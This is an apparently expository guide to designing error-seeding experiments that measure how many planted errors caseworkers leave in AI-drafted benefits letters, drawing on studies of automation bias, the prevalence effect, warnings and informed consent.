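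To use these measures, the office has to decide in advance which correct statements count towards the false-alarm rate. Peh and colleagues recommend including some surprising ones. For example, a letter might state an unusually high rent that the rent agreement confirms. A caseworker who changes it has reacted to how the figure looks without checking the file.

Planting only a few errors can distort sensitivity scores. A caseworker who catches both of two errors has a hit rate of 100%, and *z*(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns two out of two into 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%. The same correction turns ten out of ten into 95%. A caseworker who catches every error therefore appears more sensitive if she was given more of them, so the office shouldn't compare corrected individual scores between groups with different numbers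 of planted errors.

Dong and colleagues' experts caught 44% of the usable planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts had some ability to spot bad scores but were reluctant to dispute them. The researchers had altered at most three of the ten scores for each video. Because all the experts saw the same mix of correct and altered scores, we can't tell whether they would have disputed more scores if more had been wrong.

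### People miss rare things more often

Psychologists have studied this question mainly with pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. Specialists show it too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of cancers in clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

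The effect appears to come mostly from the criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

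Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, the number of letters in a session matters as well as the share that contain errors, and ten letters may be too few to reproduce how an editor's attention drifts over a whole afternoon.

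Feedback makes a large difference, and caseworkers may rarely find out whether a letter they approved was wrong. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback could even reverse the effect. Their participants judged whether coloured dots were blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, and then only 10% did. As blue dots became rarer, people became more willing to call a dot blue if they had no feedback, but less willing if they did.

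Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate. Similarly, a caseworker in the editing experiment who has corrected nothing for six letters might feel that she isn't doing her job and change wording that was fine. The same reversal appeared in an earlier study by Levari and colleagues, in which some participants judged whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. Judging proposals is closer to editing than judging dots is, which suggests that the office should count false alarms even if it is mainly interested in missed errors.

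However, people can show the ordinary effect without feedback if they already know that errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students got no feedback in the main part, but the researchers told them before each block what share of the cells were cancerous. When that share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Experienced caseworkers probably have some idea of how often their software makes mistakes, so they may resemble these students more than the people judging dots.

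Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images came with feedback, and 20% of the cells in these were cancerous for some groups and 50% for others. In the images without feedback, 20% of the cells were cancerous for every group. On those images, the groups that had seen 50% with feedback missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. If caseworkers notice enough of the planted errors, these could similarly change how they judge natural errors in the letters.

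It's hard to say how large the effect would be with AI drafts. Caruso and colleagues' comparisons used medical images, baggage scans, objects, shapes and letters, but no documents. They list habitual key-pressing among the other influences on the effect, which is less of a danger for a caseworker who can reread. Most of the low rates in their data were between 2% and 5%, with few above 10%. AI drafts can be wrong more often than that. In Taylor and colleagues' study, up to 40% of the AI-drafted notes had at least one problem. About 5% of notes had serious errors, and the picture experiments may be a better guide for those.

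Documents also have two error rates, one per document and one per statement, while a picture usually has only one. If each of ten letters has one wrong statement out of 20, every letter is faulty but only 5% of the statements are wrong. A caseworker might respond to either rate, and the experiments with pictures can't show which, so the office should record both.

The rarity of each kind of error may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that each appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 rarest, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, if nine of ten planted errors are wrong amounts, caseworkers may learn to check amounts and overlook the tenth,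 a missing appeal deadline.

### The order of good and bad drafts

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the AI. They then saw 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings by 37 percentage points among the most experienced radiologists and by 60 points among the least experienced.

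The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these falls, but we can't tell by how much from this experiment, because nobody started with wrong ones. Starting with correct suggestions is realistic enough, since someone who has used decent software for months has seen far more than ten correct drafts. But the office should treat the opening as part of the design and report it, because the same 12 errors might have done less damage if three of them had come first.

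Errors that people notice have the opposite effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers showed people which attempts had failed, whereas a caseworker can react only to the errors she notices. Bids also measure willingness to use a tool, which could fall without making anyone check its work more carefully.

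First impressions can last. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which good or bad early experiences affected how much people relied on a system. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who started with the feedback condition kept some of their caution about calling a dot blue after the feedback stopped. Similarly, a caseworker who sees three bad letters in the morning may still be suspicious in the afternoon.

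The simplest precaution is to shuffle the letters separately for each caseworker, so that each error comes early for some and late for others.

The office could also test the effect of order directly by putting the same faulty letter second for half of the caseworkers and ninth for the other half, with only clean letters before it. A higher retention rate in ninth place would suggest that trust or tiredness had built up. To test suspicion, the office could keep that letter ninth for everyone and put an obvious error in the eighth letter for half of the caseworkers.

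The office has to compare groups that it assigned at random. Comparing caseworkers who caught an earlier error with those who missed it would make catching one error seem to help with the next even if it had no effect, because careful people are more likely to catch both.

An estimate based only on the first planted error each caseworker meets can't be influenced by earlier planted errors. It would rest on just 60 results, with a margin of error of nearly 13 percentage points. It's still worth calculating, because a large gap between the results for first and later errors would suggest that the planting changed how people worked.

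### Clean drafts and different error rates for different groups

If every letter contains exactly one planted error, a caseworker who works this out can stop reading once she finds it. Including some drafts without planted errors prevents this. It also gives her a chance to leave good drafts alone, as she should with most of them. Peh and colleagues give another reason for not planting errors everywhere. In their test of AI skills, they insert errors only in tasks designed to test checking, because otherwise every score would partly measure checking.

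In most cases a faulty letter should contain one planted error. If it contains two, a caseworker who finds one may reread the letter thoroughly and find the other, and the office would then be measuring how caseworkers respond to a letter they already know is faulty. Planting several errors together makes sense if an audit shows that the software's own errors come in clusters.

The share of faulty letters should be close to the natural rate where practical. Planted errors add to the natural ones. If 20% of the AI drafts already contain an error and the office plants one in a random 20% of them, 36% will contain at least one. The office could plant fewer errors. It could also first correct the natural errors that its auditors found, but then the drafts would be better than the ones the software really produces.

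Matching the natural rate becomes impractical when errors are very rare. At a rate of 2%, 60 caseworkers editing ten letters each would see only 12 errors in total. The office then has to plant more errors than would occur naturally and check whether the higher rate changes the result, which it can do by giving two groups different error rates.

For example, both groups could edit the same ten letters, with the same two errors in the fifth and ninth. The other eight letters would have no planted errors for one group and one each for the other group. The office would compare how often each group left in the two shared errors, so any difference beyond chance would come from the surrounding letters. No one should be in both groups, because someone who has just edited ten faulty letters may still be suspicious when editing the next ten.

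With 60 caseworkers in each group and the same assumptions as before, the margin for the difference is about 14 points. Groups of this size would usually be enough to reveal a 20-point difference, like the one in the signal-detection example, but not a 5-point one. If the caseworkers with eight extra errors catch far more of the shared ones, the office should use the lower-rate group's figure to estimate ordinary performance. But at least 20% of that group's letters were faulty, so if the software's real rate is 2%, retention at work could be even higher. A third group with one error in ten letters would help to show how retention changes as errors become rarer.

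## Should participants be told that the draft may contain errors?

The benefits office also has to decide what to tell its caseworkers. If it gives them ten letters and asks them to get each one ready to send, they will probably edit much as they do at work. If it adds that some of the letters contain mistakes, they will look for them, and the retention rate will probably fall. The warning therefore suits a test of whether caseworkers are able to find mistakes, but not an estimate of how many mistakes reach claimants in ordinary work.

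### Levels of warning

| What the office tells caseworkers | What the retention rate then describes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | Editing without any reminder |
| AI can make mistakes | Ordinary work, if the software normally carries this notice |
| Some of these ten letters contain errors | Deliberate checking |
| These ten letters contain two errors | Something close to the best that caseworkers can do |
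| Which errors they missed, after each letter | How quickly caseworkers learn |

Many AI tools permanently display a warning that they can make mistakes. If the office's software does, removing the warning for the experiment would make the task less realistic, so the office should copy the screen that caseworkers normally see.

In their normal work, caseworkers don't know how many errors a batch of letters contains. A caseworker who does know may stop early or, if she is one short, keep going until she "corrects" something that was right. But telling people the number is useful for checking the planted errors. If ten people who know that a letter contains exactly one error all fail to find it, the office should check that the case file proves the statement wrong. These people can't then take part in the main experiment.

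Feedback after each letter trains the participants, so the office should leave it out of the measured letters unless it is testing the effect of training.

Experimenters can warn participants unintentionally. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for good feedback on an AI's output, which suggests to participants that there are problems to find. Asking caseworkers after every letter whether they noticed any errors would have the same effect from the second letter onwards, so such questions should wait until after the last letter.

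### An open search and a diagnosis task

Roman Gertz of the University Hospital of Cologne and colleagues put 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports and openly asked radiologists to find them. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Two senior radiologists found 89.3% of them on average. Two attending physicians and two residents (doctors still training as specialists) averaged 80.0%, and the best reader found 94.7%.

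Even people whose only task was to find errors missed at least one in twenty. They might have done better with fewer reports. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, the fastest reader took 25.1 seconds per report, or almost an hour and a half for all 200. On the other hand, some of the errors were spelling mistakes, which a reader can often spot without knowing anything about the patient.

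A 2025 trial in Pakistan was closer to everyday AI use, although it tested diagnosis rather than document editing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

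That difference is an average over all six cases, including the three with sound recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those three, the wrong recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong recommendations was probably larger.

The difference between the two studies' results does not measure the effect of a warning. The radiologists' figure is the share of errors they found, while the physicians' figure is a score for their reasoning. The physician trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), shows that physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings for and against each one, and for sensible next steps, so they could accept a wrong recommendation and still earn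 some points. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and errors.

Neither study varied the warning. All six radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and both groups of physicians had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Wrong recommendations caused the gap between the two groups of physicians, so that gap can't show whether a warning helps. To measure the effect of a warning, an experimenter has to give all participants the same drafts, with the same errors, and randomly assign them to different instructions.

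### What general warnings do

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a warning on 419 people recruited online. Each person read 18 ChatGPT answers, six of them correct, six with subtle fabrications and six with obvious ones. About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a notice on every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The notice raised the share of subtle fabrications that people rated as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and the share of obvious ones from 48% to 57%. It didn't lower their ratings of the correct answers, so it hadn't made them suspicious of everything.

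These gains are modest, and people who saw the notice still failed to flag two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. They were also about as likely to "like" or share a false answer as people who didn't see it. The notice affected people's judgments of the answers more than their actions, which is discouraging for editing because editors have to act. But all the participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so even those who didn't see the notice were probably thinking about errors more than usual.

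Other tests of warnings have been less favourable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice. Across the studies reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in work by Cabrera and colleagues they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

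The benefits office could write such a description from its audit, for instance that the software often leaves out the appeal deadline. But the choice of planted errors could then unintentionally skew the result, because the description will look excellent if half of them are omitted deadlines and useless if none are. The office should therefore plant errors in the proportions found in the audit, and report results separately for errors that the description covers and errors that it doesn't.

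*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) tested even more specific warnings, each written for the particular error in an answer to a history quiz. When the errors were most serious, participants answered 81% of the questions correctly with these warnings, 69% with a standard notice and 56% with no warning. There were only 18 participants, six in each group, so the exact figures mean little. Anyone who can write such a warning must also already know about the error, and one participant asked why the system didn't just provide the right answer.

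A warning can also make people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve logic problems and estimate the number of beans in a jar. The participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. A disclaimer and two other interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own judgment, and only on the logic problems.

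The signal-detection example from the previous section shows how a warning could harm the office's letters. Suppose the warning lowers the caseworker's criterion from 1.0 to 0.4. She then catches 80% of the errors instead of 60%, but also wrongly changes 5% of the correct statements instead of 1%. If she edits ten letters with 20 statements each, and two of the 200 statements are wrong, she corrects 0.4 more errors on average and changes about seven more correct statements. This does little harm if she only rewords them, but if she replaces correct figures with wrong ones, the warning makes the letters worse even though the retention rate improves.

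Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people become sceptical, whether they check, and whether they rely on the answer. The office can measure checking fairly easily by recording which documents in the case file each caseworker opens. If the warned caseworkers open the payslip no more often than the others, the warning hasn't led them to check the earnings, even if they say they were careful.

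### Labels and introductions

A label can affect reviewers without mentioning errors or AI. Atlassian, a workplace software company, had 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing requests to IT support. The proposal had two planted flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of support requests. Participants read a rough version, a version polished with AI, or the polished version labelled "Early Draft". Those who read the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough version to flag the missing plan, and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure. Atlassian concluded that the label almost entirely removed the effect of the polish.

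But the labelled version also included an explicit request for feedback, so the request, rather than the label, may have caused the difference. Separating the two effects would take one version with only the label and another with only the request. The participants also commented on the proposal without editing it, and a language model classified their comments. Still, the experiment should mark letters as drafts if the office's software normally does, and not otherwise.

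How the software is explained to people can also affect how many errors they let through. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI writing assistant. The researchers encouraged a "structural" understanding of the assistant (how it works) in some participants and a "functional" one (what it does) in others. The structural group accepted more suggestions with grammatical errors, and their finished letters contained more grammar, spelling and punctuation errors. Yet most people in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. The office should therefore give all its caseworkers the same introduction to the software and publish the exact wording with the results.

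Telling participants that AI wrote a draft is different from warning them that it may contain errors, and they may guess that AI wrote it even if nobody tells them. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, participants with doctorates, contrary to the overall pattern, edited the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones without being told which were which. The researchers suggest that academic experience helps people recognise AI-written text. Caseworkers who use the software every day would recognise its letters, so the office may as well tell them where the drafts came from.

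### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

People can believe a warning that an automated aid makes mistakes and still follow its wrong advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes students who did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Yet on average they followed 3.9 of its 6 wrong directives.

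In a second experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction. Students followed 3.8 of 6 wrong directives when the experimenters said that they *could* check the aid against the gauges, and 3.3 when they said that they *must*, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made no difference either. The only instruction that helped was an explanation that people tend to rely too much on such aids, with a description of the errors that result. Students who received it followed 2.6 wrong directives. Neither the instructions nor the on-screen prompt affected how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce.

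A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong directives. But some instructions did reduce the bias.

Experiencing a failure seems to have a stronger effect than hearing that one is possible. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students (one later excluded) supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid did fail during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults, and the researchers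 gave these students feedback on their performance.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly but did not report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid failed to report another fault three faults later, 22% and 18% missed it. Each group had about a dozen students, so these percentages are imprecise, but the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

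The lesson didn't carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those students had looked at all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. Similarly, a practice letter with a wrong amount might teach caseworkers to check amounts without making them better at noticing a missing deadline.

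If the same thing happens with letters, the first planted error that a caseworker catches may be a stronger warning than any notice on the screen. Warned and unwarned caseworkers would then differ less after the first error, which is another reason to analyse first errors separately. The difference may shrink more slowly than it did in the spacecraft simulation. A neglected fault there eventually pushed the readings far out of range, whereas a caseworker who misses a wrong date may never find out.

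### Consent and incomplete disclosure

Participants should know what they are agreeing to, but fully describing an error-seeding experiment also warns them about the errors. Nahar and colleagues told all their participants, including those in the no-warning group, that the texts were machine-generated and could contain fabrications. Their experiment therefore compared people who heard this once, before they began, with people who also saw a notice beside every answer. People who had heard nothing about errors might have caught even fewer than the no-warning group did. If so, the experiment underestimates the effect of a first warning.

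The alternatives are incomplete disclosure, in which the experimenter leaves something out but says nothing false, and deception. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. An office would also be deceiving its caseworkers if it planted errors in letters and then told the caseworkers, "these letters come straight from our software."

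Incomplete disclosure is usually enough for an editing experiment. The consent form could explain that caseworkers will edit ten letters drafted by AI, that the researchers can't describe every detail beforehand because doing so might change how people work, and that they will explain everything afterwards. Caseworkers could then withdraw their results. Some people will wonder what the researchers are holding back, and may edit more carefully than usual. But if all the groups sign the same form, the extra care shouldn't favour one group, so it will distort comparisons between groups less than the retention rate itself.

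Withholding information from participants is easier to justify when the experiment can't hurt anyone. The office should use invented case files and ensure that no letter reaches a real claimant. It also needs to protect the caseworkers, who may find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer. The researchers should keep individual results to themselves and show managers only averages. Hidden tests during live work raise further problems, because the staff may not have agreed to take part.

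Afterwards, the researchers should debrief the caseworkers by explaining what they withheld and why. They should go through each planted error and show the passage in the case file or the rules that proves it wrong. Otherwise, a caseworker who accepted a letter with a 14-day appeal deadline may go back to work believing that rule, when the real deadline is a month. It would also be kind to mention that other people missed errors.

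Letting participants withdraw their results can bias the experiment. Those who missed the most errors may be the most embarrassed, and if they withdraw, the retention rate will look better than it was. The office should report how many people withdrew from each group. Caseworkers also talk to each other, so if the sessions run over several weeks, the researchers may have to withhold the list of errors until the last session ends. They can still give everyone a correct summary of the rules on the day of their session.

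### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants can learn the purpose of a study from its public registry entry. The physicians' trial in Pakistan was registered about seven weeks before it began, under a title that mentioned automation bias. The public part of the entry stated that some recommendations would contain deliberately flawed information, while a hidden field specified that three of the six cases would be affected. A second registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, explains that the researchers shuffled the cases to stop participants from detecting a pattern, but shuffling wouldn't have helped against a physician who looked up the trial. Registering a study in advance is good practice, but the experimenter can choose a neutral title and, where the registry allows it, keep any mention of planted errors hidden until the last session is over.

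After the last letter and before the debriefing, the office should ask caseworkers what they thought the study was about. It should then ask whether they suspected that someone had altered the letters and, if so, when they began to. The open question should come first because the direct one would suggest an answer to it.

Leaving out the participants who guessed that errors were planted can bias the result. Suppose 20 of 60 caseworkers guessed, and left in 30% of the errors, while the other 40 left in 60%. The retention rate is 50% for everyone and 60% without the guessers. If suspicion made the 20 more careful, 60% may be the better estimate of ordinary editing. But they may have become suspicious because they were already careful and found the errors, in which case leaving them out removes the best editors. The office can't tell from a questionnaire which explanation is right, so it should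 use the figure for everyone as its main result and report the other beside it.

### When to randomise the warning

An office that only wants to know how many errors survive ordinary editing doesn't need to randomise the notice. All its caseworkers should see whatever notice the software normally carries. Randomising is worthwhile when the office is thinking of changing the notice, when it wants to know why errors survive, or when an ethics committee insists on a fuller disclosure than people get at work. In the last case, the committee would have to let one group go without the fuller disclosure until the debriefing. If it won't, the office can't measure how much the disclosure changed the result, and should treat its retention rate as probably too low.

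The office should randomise by person rather than by letter, since a caseworker can't forget a warning when she opens the next letter. The warning should come after the consent form, and everything else should be the same for both groups, including the letters, the time allowed and the introduction to the software. The office should compare the groups' false alarms as well as their retention rates. At the end, it should ask participants whether they remember seeing the warning. If nobody read it, the experiment hasn't fairly tested its effect, although it would be useful to know if nobody reads it at work either.

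Measuring the effects of small differences in wording requires a large experiment. The notice in Nahar and colleagues' study improved detection by 6 to 9 percentage points. Under the previous section's assumptions, with two planted errors per caseworker, an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference would require about 290 caseworkers in each group, which is more than most offices can spare.

With 60 caseworkers in each group, the office would do better to compare two very different instructions. The first group would see only the usual notice, and the second would also hear that some of these letters contain errors and that their job is to find them. Suppose the first group leaves in 50% of the errors and the second leaves in 20%. The office would then know that its caseworkers can find many of the errors they normally miss, and that more time or a better reason to check might help. If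 the second group still leaves in 45%, telling people to be careful is unlikely to help much, and the office should look at whether the case files are too hard to use or the errors too hard to see.

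## What is a fair comparison with writing from scratch?

A caseworker who writes a letter from scratch can't leave a planted error in it, because she starts without a draft. If the office counted her retention rate as 0%, the from-scratch arm would win regardless of what she wrote. But she can misread the payslip herself, and her mistake does the claimant as much harm as one made by the software.

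A fair comparison counts every error in the finished letters of both arms. In the from-scratch arm, all the errors are the writer's own, while in an editing arm they are the planted and natural errors that the caseworker left in, plus any she added. Someone has to check each whole letter against the case file, which takes far longer than checking whether two known errors are still there.

People who write without AI also invent content, a mistake usually blamed on AI. In the *AI-Powered Lawyering* trial, law students completed six legal tasks with a tool that retrieves legal sources, with a reasoning model, or with no AI. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), invented content was about as common in the work done without AI as in the work done with the retrieval tool. If the researchers had checked only the AI-assisted work, the retrieval tool would have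 appeared to cause a problem that the students also had without it.

Checking only the points that the draft got wrong would be quicker, but it would bias the comparison against the draft by ignoring everything that the draft included and an unaided writer would have forgotten. In Do and colleagues' study of audio descriptions, both AI drafts for a cooking video left out the on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 novices who described the video from scratch, 14 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the weaker one. The omission probably did spread to some of the editors, since chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 14 of 16 against one of six. But this example comes from a discussion of what the drafts had missed, so it doesn't show how editors did on the points that the drafts included.

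### What each comparison measures

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI draft with planted errors and the same draft without them | The total effect of the planted errors |
| Clean AI draft and writing from scratch | The effect of starting from the AI draft |
| AI draft and human draft of the same document | The effect of what kind of draft people start from |
| AI draft before and after editing | What the editing adds |

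The physicians' trial in Pakistan had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

Scoring the unedited drafts as well requires no extra participants. Takayama, Sado and colleagues did this in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (2026), a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians prepared a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote without AI. Specialists rated each document from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

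| Document | Unedited AI draft | Written without AI | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Unedited drafts were rated worse than documents the physicians wrote unaided, and edited drafts were rated better. In the main analysis, though, the edited drafts' advantage was statistically significant only for the referrals. The ratings measured overall quality, so they don't show how many factual errors remained after editing.

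Average ratings can also hide a few bad documents. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 AI-written summaries at a Dutch hospital with physicians' summaries of the same cases. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. Yet the reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI-written ones, and they rejected nine AI-written summaries. An office that looked only at the median score might conclude that the drafts need no editing.

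Comparing AI drafts with human drafts doesn't test editing against writing from scratch, because everyone starts with a draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts. Some received the published abstracts of 45 papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. The researchers told half of each group who or what had written the text. Reviewers who didn't know the source then decided whether to accept each edited abstract, and participants could earn a $15 bonus if theirs was accepted.

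| Starting text | Average characters changed | Abstracts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant. Telling people that a human had written the abstract reduced their editing by 62 characters, almost as much as the gap between human and AI text when nobody knew the source. So if an office told caseworkers which letters came from the software but not which came from a colleague, it would be testing the effect of the label as well as the draft. The label can also change the type of edits people make. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which uses the same four conditions, found that among editors with at least a master's degree, disclosing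 that AI had written a text reduced restructuring from 38% to 22% of edits and raised substitutions from 23% to 41%.

The acceptance rates are also hard to interpret because reviewers scored each edited abstract against the published one. A score of 50 meant the two were equally good, and only a higher score counted as an acceptance. An author who received the published abstract and left it unchanged should have scored about 50 and been rejected. The human-draft group therefore had to improve on the text they started from, while the AI-draft group had to beat a text they hadn't seen. Nobody wrote an abstract from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of draft is better than none.

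A human-draft arm is most useful for finding out why errors go uncorrected. The office could plant the same errors in letters drafted by colleagues and by the software. If caseworkers miss as many in their colleagues' letters, the cause is more likely to be weak checking in general than automation bias.

### An early pilot with radiologists

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran one of the few experiments that planted errors in drafts and included a comparison group without AI drafts. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two residents, each reported on 20 chest CT scans, using AI drafts for ten and a standard template for the other ten. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the scans' original reports, and the researchers used it to plant one to three errors in half of them. An experienced radiologist then checked the final reports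 for clinically significant errors.

The reports that started from AI drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that started from the template. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds to 435. Acosta and colleagues conclude that AI drafts may save time without making reports less accurate.

The time saving was statistically significant, but the accuracy result is based on only about eight errors in 30 reports with AI drafts and 11 in 29 without. If we treat the errors as independent, the data are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with AI drafts to 75% more. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the drafts did no harm. One reader took longer on average with the AI drafts (1,015 seconds against 947), although that reader's median time fell slightly.

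A bigger problem is that nobody wrote from scratch. The template described a normal patient, with lines such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) already filled in. On a scan that showed an effusion, this line was false until the reader changed it. The template was in effect a draft with an error wherever it described an abnormal finding as normal, so the experiment compared two kinds of editing. That comparison is reasonable if radiologists normally work from such templates, as Acosta and colleagues say they do, but it doesn't show how either group would have compared with people starting from a blank page.

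The AI drafts also had their abnormal findings highlighted, correct or not, while the template had none to highlight. Highlighting could help a reader spot an invented finding, or distract her from an abnormality that the draft missed. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the draft and the highlighting.

The drafts without planted errors were probably better than real ones, too. GPT-4 took their findings from the original reports, so it never had to interpret a scan. How well the AI drafts did therefore depended on how many errors the researchers chose to add. The results don't separate planted errors that survived from errors the readers made themselves, so there is no retention rate. Acosta and colleagues call the study a pilot and ask for a larger trial with real AI drafts. Four of them worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of the four had co-founded.

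### What both arms need to have in common

"From scratch" should mean whatever people would do without the AI system, which seldom means starting from a blank page. If the office's caseworkers normally start from a standard letter with gaps for the amount and the date, the from-scratch arm should get that letter, and the AI drafts should use the same layout. Takayama and colleagues gave both groups templates with the same structure, and removed the instructions meant for the AI from one set so that nobody would lose time deleting them. Both groups could copy and paste from the patient record.

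The two arms also need the same case files, or files of equal difficulty. Do and colleagues had novices write from scratch only for two easy cooking videos, because harder ones would have made the sessions too long and tiring. For the easy videos, writing from scratch took 38 minutes on average, editing the weaker drafts took 30, and editing the better ones took 14. These times can be compared with each other, but they don't show how writing from scratch would compare with editing for the neuroscience or origami videos. Some participants thought drafts were especially useful for technical material, yet the drafts for those two videos also contained subtle errors that nearly every editor missed.

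*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes a way to match difficulty exactly. For each patient's chest X-ray, one junior radiologist revised an AI draft and another wrote a report without one. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital issued them. If a supervisor also checks the benefits office's letters, the office should score them both before and after her check, since she may remove much of the difference between the letters edited from AI drafts and those written from scratch.

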